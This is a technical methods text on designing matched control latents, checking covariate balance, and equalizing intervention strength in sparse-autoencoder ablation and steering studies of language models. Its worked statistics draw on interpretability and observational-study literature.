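To make a causal claim about content, researchers would need a variable they can assign. They could train many small networks on the same texts and randomly choose for each network whether the correct answer depends on sentiment or on some other property, such as length. Any systematic difference in how much the networks rely on sentiment would then come from that choice. This experiment would show what makes networks use sentiment, but it would not identify the content of a particular latent in an existing language model.

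## Control features and mixed-feature sets

The most convenient controls for a latent are other latents from the same SAE. They share its layer and training run, and their directions also help reconstruct real activations. If intervening on a sentiment latent does more damage than intervening on a random direction, the cause could be the latent's content or merely that it was learned. Comparing it with a cooking latent from the same SAE, which is also learned but unrelated to sentiment, controls for the second explanation.

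Learned latents are also usually harder to beat than random directions, because more of them have a noticeable effect. *Many Are My Names* steered a chatbot at three layers with latents and with random isotropic directions of matched size. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions had no distinct effect, compared with 21% to 26% of the latents. These latents had passed a filter, so unfiltered latents from the SAE might have less effect.

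Isotropic directions can sometimes be too strict instead. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) examines attempts to stop a language model from revealing personal information by suppressing latents. In some tests, an isotropic direction had a larger effect than the selected latent. The paper suggests that such a direction may push activations to places where real ones never go, and so disrupt predictions for reasons unrelated to personal information. To check this, it repeats each edit with 20 other latents from the same SAE. If the selected latent has activation z at a token and decoder direction d, and a control latent has decoder direction d′, the control edit is

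h′ = h + α ‖z d‖ d′/‖d′‖.

A control edit can keep the position and size of the original edit and change only its direction. Isotropic pushes have sometimes had larger effects than pushes along latents, but Lee and Heimersheim found the reverse in GPT-2, so it makes sense to run both controls.

Latents from a different SAE are less suitable as controls, even if both SAEs describe the same layer. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) points out that if one SAE reconstructs activations as well as the other with half as many active latents, each active latent carries more of the activation, so ablating one removes more.

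However, a same-dictionary control tests whether sentiment matters more than the content of a typical latent, not whether it matters at all. If the sentiment latent only ties with the cooking latent, the network may still use both.

### Drawing the controls

The simplest way to choose control latents is to pick them at random from the whole SAE, but most latents are inactive at any given token. Suppose 100 of 16,384 latents are active where the researcher makes the edit. A random set of 16 latents then contains 0.1 active ones on average, and contains none about 90% of the time. Ablating the random set usually changes nothing, so ablating almost any set of active latents would have a larger effect.

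Projecting a latent's direction out of the activation avoids this problem, because it removes the activation's component along that direction whether or not the latent is active. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, used this method to look for latents behind spatial reasoning in models that take images and text. In PaliGemma 2, their ten best latents came from eight layers, so they drew random latents from the same eight layers, mostly one per layer. Removing a selected latent's direction lowered accuracy on spatial questions by an average of 12.3 points, compared with 0.46 points for a random latent's direction.

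Even so, these random latents were a weak control. When Batra and colleagues selected latents only because they fired more often on spatial questions, removing them cut spatial accuracy by 15.1 points, easily enough to beat the random latents. But it also cut accuracy on general questions about images by 25.9 points. Removing the latents from the full selection procedure lowered general accuracy by only 0.1 points, which is better evidence that those latents are specific to spatial reasoning.

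Researchers can also match controls to the targets on firing frequency and activation size, using the algorithms from the previous section. When the target is a set of latents, each control should be a set too. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports a set of nine latents involved in a task that the model learns from examples in its prompt. Ablating this set reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating each of 20 matched sets of nine left it at 93.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0. Given that mean and standard deviation, none of the 20 control accuracies can be lower than about 76%, so ablating the target set reduced accuracy more than ablating any control set. This gives p = 1/21, or about 0.048.

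The effect is much smaller in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). Ablating 26 latents lowered Llama-3.3-70B's rate of self-correction during steering from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating matched sets raised it to 4.2%. Both kinds of ablation affected the quality of the model's first attempts about equally, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation for the drop. But with only three matched sets, the lowest possible p-value is 0.25.

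### When the outcome favors the target

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (July 2026), which studies latents that respond to a single word and its variants, matches controls to each latent individually. The researchers ablated each latent wherever it was active and measured the change in the word's logit, the model's raw score for that word as the next token. Each latent had five controls from the same SAE that were not single-token latents and whose average activation, when active, was within a factor of two of the latent's own. The researchers measured the controls' effects at the same positions and on the same word's logit.

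The main comparison covers 2,626 pairs from GemmaScope and 4,574 from BatchTopK, two families of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. The paper ranks the pairs by the size of the difference in damage between target and control, then reports a rank-biserial correlation. This is the share of the rank total from pairs where the target did more damage, minus the share from the other pairs. A value of 0 means no tendency either way, and 1 means the target did more damage in every pair.

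| Latents compared | Rank-biserial correlation | Share of the rank total where the target did more damage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.56 to 0.70 | 78% to 85% |
| Lowest quarter by activation | 0.27 to 0.43 | 64% to 72% |
| Highest quarter by activation | 0.69 to 0.83 | 85% to 92% |

The effect persists in the lowest quarter, so it is not limited to very active latents. But the correlation measures the effect's consistency, not its size. With GemmaScope, the median change in the word's logit was −0.0024 for single-token latents and −0.00006 for controls. A change of −0.0024 lowers the word's odds by about a quarter of a percent. The average change was much larger in some late layers, such as −0.475 at layer 24.

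A twofold difference in activation could hardly explain a fortyfold difference in effect. However, a control whose average activation when active matches the target's may still be inactive at the positions where the target fires. If the controls were ablated using their own activations at those positions, the ablations would usually have removed nothing, which may partly explain why they had so little effect.

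The choice of outcome also somewhat favors the targets. A latent for "dog" has an obvious connection to the score of "dog" that a latent for legal language lacks. Most specialized latents would probably beat random controls on an outcome chosen to suit them.

The choice of latents adds to this advantage, because the researchers ablated latents whose decoder directions were close to a word's input embedding. Gemma models use the same embeddings to read words and to score possible next words. If we ignore the layers between the latent and the output, ablating a latent with activation f and decoder direction d changes the score of a word with embedding e by −f(d·e). This change is negative whenever d and e point in similar directions.

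The researchers tried to rule this out by matching controls on the cosine similarity between d and e, but found few matches. The median single-token latent had between zero and two candidates within a tolerance of 0.02 at the Gemma layers they examined, and none at the four Llama layers. The few close matches support a real effect in Gemma, where the median change was +0.00004 for 315 controls and −0.0032 for 590 single-token latents.

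For Llama, the researchers had to use the nearest available latents as controls, and their similarity typically differed from the target's by 0.51. Even these poorly aligned controls produced 35% to 69% of the average effect of the single-token latents. Better-aligned controls might have produced more, so the Llama comparison does not show how much of the effect comes from alignment.

A crossed design would address the problem of which outcome to measure. The researcher ablates the "dog" latent and the "table" latent separately and measures the scores of both words each time. If each latent mainly affects its own word, the effects are specific. To claim that single-token latents matter more than other latents, the researcher needs an outcome that favors neither group, such as the overall change in the model's predictions.

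### Five concepts reduced to one

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* (2026) shows how much a same-dictionary null can change a conclusion. It studies a small network that forecasts the implied volatility of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Implied volatility is the size of future price swings that traders expect, inferred from the prices of options on the fund.

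A standard analysis found five families of concepts that recurred across SAE seeds: moneyness (how an option's strike price compares with the current price), the current price, interest rates, and earlier values of skew and curvature, two measures of how volatility varies between options. Probes also predicted several of these quantities from the latents, with an R² of 0.27 to 0.49 on new data.

The researchers then patched latents and measured the absolute change in the forecast. An absolute change is never negative, so almost any patch appears to have some effect. They therefore compared each latent with other latents chosen at random from the same SAE. The effect for moneyness was 4.49 times its baseline (p < 0.001). The average effects of the other four families were no larger than their baselines.

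Another test measured whether patching a moneyness latent and a skew latent together had an effect beyond their separate effects. Compared with 300 random pairs, this interaction had p = 0.030, which by the Monte Carlo formula means that about eight random pairs had an interaction at least as large. The result would not be significant after correcting for even two tests.

The paper concludes that the concepts an SAE encodes and the concepts a model uses are distinct populations. The evidence for moneyness is strong, but the ties show only that the other four concepts matter no more than the content of an average latent, so the network may still use them.

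### Equal counts are not equal edits

Comparisons between sets of latents raise a further problem, because sets with the same number of latents can change the activation by very different amounts. Suppose a researcher steers with n latents at once, each with a decoder direction of length 1 and a strength of 1. If every pair of directions has cosine similarity c, the squared length of their sum is

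‖d₁ + … + dₙ‖² = n + n(n − 1)c.

The squared length of the sum of n unit-length directions is n, from the dot product of each direction with itself, plus the n(n − 1) dot products between different directions. Sixteen latents about one concept, with pairwise cosine similarity 0.3, give a squared length of 16 + 240 × 0.3 = 88, so their sum has length 9.4. Sixteen perpendicular latents about unrelated concepts give a sum of length 4. At the same nominal strength, the first set moves the activation more than twice as far.

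Real similarities can be lower. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* found an average similarity of 0.103 between single-token latents and 0.022 between other latents in the first layer of GPT-2. With these averages, the sum of sixteen unit vectors would have a length of 6.4 for single-token latents and 4.6 for the others.

A researcher can equalize the total lengths by multiplying the perpendicular directions by 2.35, but then each control latent has 2.35 times the strength of a target latent. Equalizing the lengths without changing the strengths would take 88 perpendicular latents instead of 16. The control set therefore can't match the target set in number of latents, individual strength and total length at once.

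*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used random control directions with the same length as the combined edit. It steered a Llama model with three latents whose pairwise similarities were 0.040, 0.025 and 0.035, so their sum had length √(3 + 2 × 0.1) = 1.789. At a strength of 10, the edit and the controls therefore both had length 17.9. A control of length 10 would have been little more than half as long as the edit.

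For ablation, the length also depends on how active the latents are. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the latents of an SAE by how closely their decoder directions aligned with a probe direction that separated true statements from false ones. They also ranked the latents by gradient, meaning how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Then they ablated sets of 16 latents.

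| How they chose the 16 latents | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's output, counting activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

All four selected sets beat the random one, but this is weak evidence because 16 random latents from this SAE of 16,384 would mostly be inactive. Comparing the selected sets with each other is more useful. The latents most aligned with the probe removed 13.9% of the activation's length. Those high on both rankings removed only 5.7% but flipped twice as many answers, so the size of the edit can't explain the difference. Alignment with a probe is therefore a poor predictor of which latents affect the answer, at least in this model and layer.

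Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, built controls of equal length when testing whether a model's written reasoning involves the same latents as its direct answer. They identified the latents that were active at the answer token both with and without the reasoning, ablated them in the run without reasoning, and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell.

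The control latents were chosen from those active only in the run without reasoning, which avoids ablating inactive latents. For the norm-matched control, these latents were added in random order until their total contribution had the same norm as that of the shared latents, within a set tolerance. On one set of logic questions, ablating the shared latents in Qwen3-8B lowered the answer's probability by about 0.70, compared with 0.17 for an equal number of control latents and 0.14 for the norm-matched set. The margin was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where ablating the shared latents lowered the probability by about 0.32 on a set of science questions, compared with 0.14 for the norm-matched set.

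However, there may not have been enough control latents. On the logic questions, the shared latents in Llama made up 61% of all latents active in either run. If n latents are active in each run and x of them are shared, then x/(2n − x) = 0.61, so x is about 0.76n. That leaves only 0.24n latents for the controls, about a third of the number needed to match the count. These may also have been too few to match the length, in which case part of the gap reflects the smaller edit made with the controls. This is a failure of overlap, and reporting the length each control set reached would show whether it happened.

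### Controls that contain the target's content

A mixed-feature set is a control set of latents from many unrelated concepts. Unlike the mixtures of two activations described earlier, it consists of individual latents that a researcher can inspect. The researcher needs to inspect them because some may carry the target's content.

Suppose that ablating any set of this size does g units of general damage, and that ablating the full sentiment content does another E units. If a share p of the control set carries sentiment and effects add up, the control set does g + pE units of damage. The comparison then gives

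(g + E) − (g + pE) = (1 − p)E.

If 4 of 16 control latents are about sentiment and the true effect is 8 points of accuracy, the measured effect is only 6 points.

For a random set of latents from a large SAE, p is usually small. Stricter matching can raise p, because latents that fire on the same tokens with similar strength are more likely to be related. Researchers can exclude latents that are close to the targets in direction or that fire on the same words, but each exclusion makes good matches harder to find.

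Wang and colleagues ran another test in which p was probably large. They replaced the whole activation with the contribution of the shared latents alone and measured how much of the answer's probability this recovered. Averaged over models and datasets, the shared latents recovered 105% and random sets of the same size recovered 45%. For Llama on the logic questions, the figures were 102% and 92%, so the shared latents seem only slightly better than random sets there.

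But the random sets were drawn from all the latents active in the direct run, including the shared ones, which by the estimate above would have made up about 76% of a random set. If effects were additive, the gap would have been about 41 points if the control had excluded shared latents, and the measured gap of 10 points would be only 24% of that. Effects on probabilities are not exactly additive, so the corrected figure is only a rough guide.

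### Redundant pathways

A feature the network uses can also fail to beat its controls because another feature does the same job. In the earlier example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, either of two units, A and B, can carry the input X to the output Y. With X = 1, the ablations give the following results.

| Ablated | Y | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
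| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| An unrelated unit | 1 | 0 |

A and B each score the same as the unrelated unit, although together they carry all of the network's information about X. The paper calls this overdetermination. It also cites the "hydra effect", in which other pathways compensate after an ablation.

Ablating A and B together reveals their role, but a researcher who does not know which latents back each other up has many pairs to try, since 100 active latents form 4,950 pairs. The researcher could instead ablate a random half of the other latents in each trial before testing A. B is missing in half of these trials, and ablating A then does 1 unit of damage, so its average damage is 0.5. Ablating the unrelated unit still does no damage. In a real network, removing half of the latents could disrupt so much that the result means little, so a smaller share may work better.

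We can also add the feature instead of removing it, as in the earlier test that forced A to 1 while X was 0. That changes the output, while setting the unrelated unit to 1 does not. This shows that A can affect the output, but not that the network needs it.

How redundant a feature looks may depend on the SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* ranked words by how strongly the activation pointed toward each, before and after an ablation. A latent's word stayed within twice its original rank for 96% to 98% of latents in the SAEs for two Llama-based models, but for only 62% to 71% in the SAEs for Gemma-2. The models also differ, so this comparison alone cannot show whether the SAEs or the models are responsible.

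### Mixed or coherent sets

Redundancy also biases comparisons in favor of single-concept sets over mixed sets. Suppose each concept in a network is carried by two interchangeable latents, and losing any concept completely lowers the score on a general test by 5 points. Ablating both sentiment latents lowers the score by 5 points. Ablating a mixed pair, such as one cooking latent and one law latent, doesn't lower the score, because each concept still has its other latent. The sentiment pair has a 5-point larger effect even though every concept matters equally.

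A coherent control set, whose latents are all about one other concept, corrects this. Ablating both cooking latents also causes a 5-point drop, so the sentiment pair no longer has an advantage. A coherent control also accounts for the tendency of latents about one concept to fire on the same tokens and point in similar directions. If the target set has a larger effect than mixed sets, this shows that it does more than an assortment of latents. If it also has a larger effect than coherent sets, that is evidence that the particular concept matters.

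A researcher can draw thousands of mixed sets from one SAE, but each coherent set requires another concept with enough latents. Several sets about a single concept, such as cooking, would give little information about how much concepts differ. With one set per concept, a researcher needs at least 20 other concepts to get p below 0.05.

The concept that the control latents represent also matters. Tiwari and colleagues found that ablating the latents high on both rankings flipped 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". These latents might represent factual truth, or they might just promote the word "True". Using latents about cooking as a control would not distinguish the two explanations. A better control would be latents that promote the word "True" in computer code, where it is a program value rather than a judgment about a fact. If ablating those latents flipped as many answers,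 the effect would probably have more to do with the word than with truth.

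## Checking balance between target and control features

A matching algorithm returns the closest controls available, which may still differ substantially from the target features. The researcher therefore has to check how similar the targets' and controls' covariates are before ablating any latents.

### Measures of balance

The most common measure is the standardized mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between two group means divided by a pooled standard deviation:

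SMD = (x̄_T − x̄_C) / √[(s_T² + s_C²) / 2],

where x̄_T and x̄_C are a covariate's means for targets and controls, and s_T and s_C are its standard deviations.

Suppose the covariate is the base-10 logarithm of firing frequency. The targets have a mean of −2.0, or about one token in 100, and a standard deviation of 0.5. The possible controls have a mean of −3.0, or one token in 1,000, and a standard deviation of 0.7. The pooled standard deviation is √[(0.25 + 0.49)/2] = 0.608, so the SMD is 1.0/0.608 = 1.64. If the matched controls have a mean of −2.05, the SMD falls to 0.05/0.608, or about 0.08.

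The second calculation uses the pooled standard deviation from before matching. Matching usually narrows the spread of the controls, so an SMD computed with a new pooled value would reflect both that change and the change in means. For example, if a strict caliper left both groups with a standard deviation of 0.25, recalculating the pooled value would give an SMD of 0.20 for the same difference of 0.05.

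The SMD also depends on whether it is computed on raw or log frequencies. If log frequencies are normally distributed in each group, the two unmatched groups have an SMD of only about 0.64 on raw frequencies, because a few very frequent latents inflate the standard deviation.

The variance ratio is the covariate's variance among targets divided by its variance among controls, so a ratio of 1 means equal spread. In this example, it is 0.25/0.49 = 0.51 before matching. *Does capitation affect patient satisfaction and prevalence of out-of-pocket payments*, a study of health insurance in Ghana, uses a range of 0.8 to 1.25 that it credits to the statistician Donald Rubin.

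Even when mean activations match, unequal spread can bias the comparison if the outcome is not linear in activation. Suppose again that ablation damage is 0.04 times the square of activation. Targets and controls both have a mean activation of 4, but the standard deviation is 2 for targets and 1 for controls. The average square is the squared mean plus the variance, so the average damage is 0.04 × 20 = 0.80 for targets and 0.04 × 17 = 0.68 for controls. The SMD is zero, but the difference in spread alone produces a gap of 0.12.

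Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, shows that the SMD can miss such differences. The study used data on 9,104 heart-attack patients, about a third of whom were prescribed a statin at discharge. Propensity-score matching lowered the largest SMD among 24 covariates from 0.91 to 0.03. Afterward, however, 6 of the 11 continuous covariates had variance ratios outside the range that chance would usually produce, and the ratio for blood sodium was 0.77. After Austin allowed curved relationships in the propensity model and matched again, every ratio was between 0.91 and 1.03.

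Combinations of covariates can also be out of balance. In one of Austin's simulations, the treatment had no effect, but the chance of getting it depended on the product of two covariates. When the propensity model left out the product, each covariate had an SMD of only 0.04 after matching, but the estimated effect was 0.35. The SMD of the product was 0.45, which would have revealed the problem. For latents, this could happen if controls that fire often tend to fire weakly, while targets that fire often tend to fire strongly.

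Two groups can have the same mean and variance but different distributions. Suppose half of the controls have a log frequency of −1.5 and the other half −2.5. Their mean is −2.0 and their standard deviation is 0.5, the same as for the targets. But no control fires on about one token in 100, where targets are most common. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which the software guide *assessing balance* describes as a useful supplement to the SMD, detects this difference. It is the largest gap between the shares of the two groups at or below any given value of the covariate. If the targets follow a normal distribution, 16% of them are at or below −2.5, compared with 50% of the controls, so the statistic is 0.34.

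A researcher should also report the share of targets retained, because discarding the targets that are hardest to match is an easy way to improve balance. Austin's first match kept 2,430 of 3,049 treated patients, or 80%.

### The 0.1 threshold

Researchers commonly call a covariate balanced if its SMD is below 0.1 in absolute value. *Optimal Caliper Width for Propensity Score Matching of Three Treatment Groups* traces the use of the SMD for checking balance to Flury and Riedwyl in 1986. Psychologists call the same quantity Cohen's effect size, and Cohen described a value of 0.2 as small. Austin calculates that at an SMD of 0.1, group membership explains only 0.25% of the covariate's variance.

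The 0.1 threshold is a convention. Austin wrote in 2009 that some researchers had proposed it but there was no consensus, and that the right value probably depends on how strongly the covariate predicts the outcome. Kaul and Kim cite a similar remark from 2015 that researchers had adopted 0.1 but the best setting depends on the problem. Some studies now use 0.1 as a pass mark, while others allow 0.2. In *The necessity of validity diagnostics when drawing causal inferences from observational data*, a drug-safety study, a comparison fails if any covariate's imbalance reaches 0.1.

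Converting the SMD into units of the outcome is more informative. In the earlier example, where damage rises by 0.2 units per unit of activation and activation has a standard deviation of 2, an SMD of 0.1 creates a false gap of 0.04 units of damage. That is minor if the measured gap is 0.3, but it would explain most of a gap of 0.05.

With small samples, the SMD often exceeds the threshold by chance, as in the earlier example of 30 pairs. For two groups of n latents from the same population, the SMD has a standard deviation of about √(2/n), so each group needs about 770 latents for the SMD to stay within ±0.1 in 95% of samples.

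### Why significance tests measure balance badly

Some researchers instead test whether the covariate means differ significantly, and treat a p-value above 0.05 as evidence of balance. But the p-value depends on the number of latents as well as on the imbalance. With 1,000 targets and 1,000 controls, an SMD of 0.2 gives a t-statistic of 0.2 × √(1,000/2) = 4.5, which is highly significant. If the researcher deletes 95% of each group at random and the SMD stays at 0.2, the t-statistic falls to 1.0 and the groups pass the test. With tens of thousands of latents, even a trivial difference is significant.

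Imai and colleagues, whom Austin cites, also argue that balance is a property of the sample. Significance tests are for drawing conclusions about a wider population, but a leftover difference in firing frequency biases a comparison of these particular latents even if it arose by chance.

Austin's suggestion for small samples has a related weakness. It involves randomly swapping covariate values within pairs many times and accepting an SMD that falls within the middle 95% of the resulting SMDs, which is equivalent to a permutation test at the 5% level. With 100 pairs of patients, this would accept an SMD of 0.23 for hemoglobin, which can still cause substantial bias. The 95% range is useful, though, for judging whether a better propensity model could help.

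### Latents matched on firing frequency

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* is a good example because it reports balance, retention and results together. It studies dominant latents, which account for the largest average share of an SAE's total activation. A language model uses each latent's explanation to rank three texts by how strongly they activate the latent. The explanation score is the share of rankings that are exactly right, which would be about 17% for guessing.

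The most dominant quarter of latents scored lower than the rest, but they also fire more often, which might make them harder to explain. Each dominant latent was therefore paired with the less dominant latent from the same SAE that was closest in frequency rank, and each control was used only once. A caliper of 0.05 limited the difference in frequency rank within each pair to five percentile points.

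| Comparison | Dominant latents retained | SMD of firing frequency | Accuracy gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | All | 0.715 | −1.59 (−2.30 to −0.89) |
| Caliper 0.20 | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 (−2.85 to −1.16) |
| Caliper 0.10 | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 (−3.07 to −1.07) |
| Caliper 0.05 | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 (−3.67 to −1.24) |

The gap remained at every caliper, including the two that brought the SMD below 0.1, so firing frequency alone does not explain it. The gap grew after matching, but this does not show that frequency had been hiding part of it, because the rows cover different sets of latents. At the strictest caliper, 45% of the dominant latents had no acceptable control, and these were probably the ones that fire most often.

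Suppose half of the dominant latents fire very often and are as easy to explain as the rest of the SAE, while the other half score 3 points lower. The overall gap between the dominant latents and the rest is then 1.5 points. If the caliper removes the frequently firing half, the gap doubles to 3 points, even if frequency has no effect on the scores.

Comparing the retained dominant latents with the entire unmatched pool would separate these explanations. Any change from −1.59 would come from dropping latents, and any further change after matching would come from using different controls. Without that comparison, the −2.45 applies only to dominant latents that have less dominant counterparts of similar frequency. The intervals are also wide enough that the differences between calipers could be due to chance.

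### An audit of donor prompts

Patching raises the same problem, because the researcher must choose a donor prompt for each prompt under study. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, patched activations between factual prompts in GPT-2 small. When they replaced the first MLP block's output on "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the correct answer fell from first place to 95th.

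Each component's score is the average squared change in the model's preference for the correct answer, divided by twice the variance of that preference. Across 500 pairs, the first MLP block ranked first of 24 components with a score of 0.181, although it ranked between 9th and 13th on three standard measures of importance.

They drew each donor from the ten prompts closest in how strongly the model preferred the right answer and in how much each layer contributed to that preference. They had not matched on the prompts' subject matter, so they checked three other covariates afterward. Prompt length was balanced, with an SMD of 0.041, and the rough category of the answer was just within their limit. The type of relation, such as ownership or citizenship, was not balanced.

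The SMD does not work for a covariate with many unordered categories, so they used Cramér's V. For two groups, V equals √(χ²/N), where χ² measures how far the category counts depart from those expected if both groups had the same proportions, and N is the total count. V is 0 if the groups have the same mix of categories and 1 if they share none. For relation type, V was 0.229, more than twice the conventional limit of 0.1.

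That limit is too strict here, since even random pairing gave 0.173. The reported p-value of 0.018 implies about 34 relation types. With that many types and 1,000 prompts, chance would produce a V of about √(33/1,000) = 0.18. The imbalance beyond chance was therefore modest.

V can also miss the imbalance that matters most. If every prompt had a donor with the same relation, the two groups would have the same mix of relations and V would be 0, but no patch would introduce a different relation. In a separate experiment, the first MLP block scored 0.081 when donors shared the prompt's relation and 0.214 when both subject and relation differed.

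Guo and colleagues dealt with this by reweighting the pairs. They divided the frequency each pair's combination of relations would have if prompts and donors were paired independently by the combination's actual frequency, and used the result as the pair's weight. For example, if a combination occurs in 2% of pairs but would occur in 1% under independent pairing, each of those pairs counts half. After reweighting, the first MLP block still ranked first, and its score rose to 0.197 (95% interval 0.137 to 0.242). One would expect a small rise if the original donors had shared the prompt's relation too often.

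The reweighting lowered the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, from 500 to about 376. Reweighting also cannot add combinations that never occurred. The score varied widely between relations. It was 0.93 for prompts about ownership but 0.10 or less for half of the 22 relations that had at least ten prompts. A different mix of prompts could therefore give a very different average, even with well-balanced donors.

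### When balanced groups give wrong p-values

An imbalance small enough to pass every check can still invalidate a test. The matched latents described earlier differ in log frequency by 0.05 on average, for an SMD of 0.08. If content has no effect but damage rises by 0.4 units for each unit of log frequency, this difference creates a false gap in damage of 0.02 units. If the difference in damage within pairs has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05 with 100 pairs, and the false gap hardly matters. With 10,000 pairs the standard error is 0.005, so a test at the 5% level would be significant about 98% of the time.

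Guo and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *On the statistical role of inexact matching in observational studies*, ran simulations with four covariates and no treatment effect. They used a paired randomization test, which compares the observed result with results from randomly swapping the treated and control labels within pairs. The false-positive rate exceeded the intended 5% and appeared to increase as the sample size grew from 200 to 2,000 units. A standard test for imbalance, run on every simulated dataset, never detected a problem.

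How well matching balances continuous covariates depends on how many there are. Jin (2026) proves in *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?* that with up to three, the best one-to-one matching leaves an imbalance that becomes negligible compared with sampling error as the sample grows. The typical distance between neighbors among n points in d dimensions is about n^(−1/d). Most of the differences within pairs cancel, and the remainder is roughly proportional to the squared distance, n^(−2/d). Sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/2). With three covariates, the imbalance shrinks faster than that. With four it can shrink at the same rate, and with five or more it can shrink more slowly, in which case larger samples make the p-values less accurate.

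Jin assumes that controls outnumber targets at every value of the covariates and that no confounder is missing. Under those conditions, matching latents on firing frequency, activation size and decoder norm would be safe in large samples, but adding a fourth continuous covariate might not be.

The usual remedy is to adjust for the leftover differences after matching, as Guo and Rothenhäusler recommend. For latents, a researcher could fit

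Δyᵢ = τ + βᵀΔxᵢ + noise,

where Δyᵢ is the difference in damage within pair i and Δxᵢ lists the differences in its covariates. The intercept τ estimates the gap for a pair with identical covariates. This requires the relationship to be roughly linear, but matching has already made the differences small, so a moderately wrong model does less harm.

*Covariate-adaptive randomization inference in matched designs* (2022) also found much higher false-positive rates in simulations when the analysis ignored differences within pairs and the matching used no caliper. *Randomization-Based Inference for Average Treatment Effects in Inexactly Matched Observational Studies* (2023) proposes reweighting the pairs according to their remaining imbalance. *Propensity Score Propagation* (Heng, Shen and Guo, 2026) generates many plausible sets of propensity scores, computes a confidence interval from each, and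 reports the union of the intervals.

### Hidden differences

None of these methods corrects for unmeasured properties. For instance, the dominant latents might be harder to explain because more of them respond to grammar or position, and the SMD of firing frequency would not reveal this difference.

Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden difference would have to be to overturn a result. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (Lin, Fogarty and Xu, 2026) illustrates it with a 1964 study that matched 36,975 heavy smokers with nonsmokers. In 122 pairs, exactly one of the two men died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those pairs it was the smoker.

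If smoking has no effect and nothing hidden differs within pairs, the man who died is equally likely to be the smoker or the nonsmoker. A hidden trait, such as a gene that promotes both smoking and cancer, could change that. The researcher assumes that the trait multiplies a man's odds of being the smoker by at most Γ (gamma), so the probability that the man who died was the smoker is at most Γ/(1 + Γ). The researcher then computes the p-value for this worst case and increases Γ until the result is no longer significant, which happens at Γ = 5.6 for the smoking study.

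The worst case is quite extreme, because it requires that in all 122 pairs the man who died had the trait and the other did not. When Lin and colleagues instead assumed that each man had between a 10% and 90% chance of having the trait, the hidden bias needed to overturn the result rose to Γ = 14.5.

The same calculation works for matched latents. Suppose a researcher ablates 100 sentiment latents and their matched controls, and the sentiment latent does more damage in 70 pairs. The worst-case p-value is the probability of at least 70 successes in 100 trials when each succeeds with probability Γ/(1 + Γ).

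| Γ | Highest probability that the more damaging latent is the target | Worst-case p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00004 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.025 |
| 1.6 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

The result holds up to a Γ of about 1.6. Nobody assigns content to latents at random, so Γ is best read here as a limit on how unevenly a hidden property is spread between targets and controls. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, which fails if latents overlap, and exactly matched, which fails if their frequencies still differ.

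Comparison with a measured covariate helps in judging whether 1.6 is large. In the log-frequency example, if both distributions are normal, the odds of being a target are about 20 times as high for a latent that fires on one token in 100 as for one that fires on one in 1,000. A hidden property could therefore explain the 70 pairs even if it were distributed far less unevenly between targets and controls than firing frequency is, as long as it was closely tied to ablation damage.

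## Making interventions equal in strength and position

Even when targets and controls are well balanced, an intervention can change activations more for one set than for the other, or change them at different tokens. Either difference can create a gap in outcomes that has nothing to do with what the features represent.

### Why equal directions give unequal edits

If v has length 1, steering with αv moves the activation h by |α|, whatever the direction of v. Ablating v moves h by |h·v|, the length of h's projection onto v.

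Suppose activations have an average projection of 12 onto a sentiment direction and 2 onto a random one. Steering at strength 5 moves them by 5 along either direction, but ablation moves them by an average of 12 along the sentiment direction and 2 along the random one.

Giving two vectors the same length does not make their ablations equally strong, because the usual ablation formula, set out in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026), first rescales the direction to length 1. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compares ablating a fitted direction with ablating "a random direction of equal norm" on two sets of 50 test items. In the first set, the behavior under study appeared 21 times without ablation, 9 times with the fitted direction ablated, and 19 times with the random one ablated; in the second, the counts were 23, 5, and 23. Ablating the random direction still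 changed the wording of 42 completions in the first set and 44 in the second. But equal norms do not show that the two ablations moved the activations equally far, so the size of the edits could explain part of the difference between the fitted and random results.

There are several ways to make the edits equal in the example, each with a drawback. Subtracting 12 units along the random direction changes its projection from 2 to −10, a value real activations may never have. Removing only a sixth of the sentiment projection keeps the activation in its usual range but no longer tests full removal. Covariance-matched controls help with the part of the projection that varies between tokens, but a projection that is 12 at every token has no variance to match. Setting the projection to its average instead of zero avoids this problem. If projections have a standard deviation of 3, the typical edit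 then has a length of about 3.

Whichever method researchers choose, they should report the realized edits, as Eftekharizadeh did in the cue experiment.

### Measures of strength

| Measure | Known before the model responds? | What matching on it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Edit length, ‖h′ − h‖ | Yes | Nothing about the response |
| Edit length relative to the activation, ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖ | Yes | Nothing about the response |
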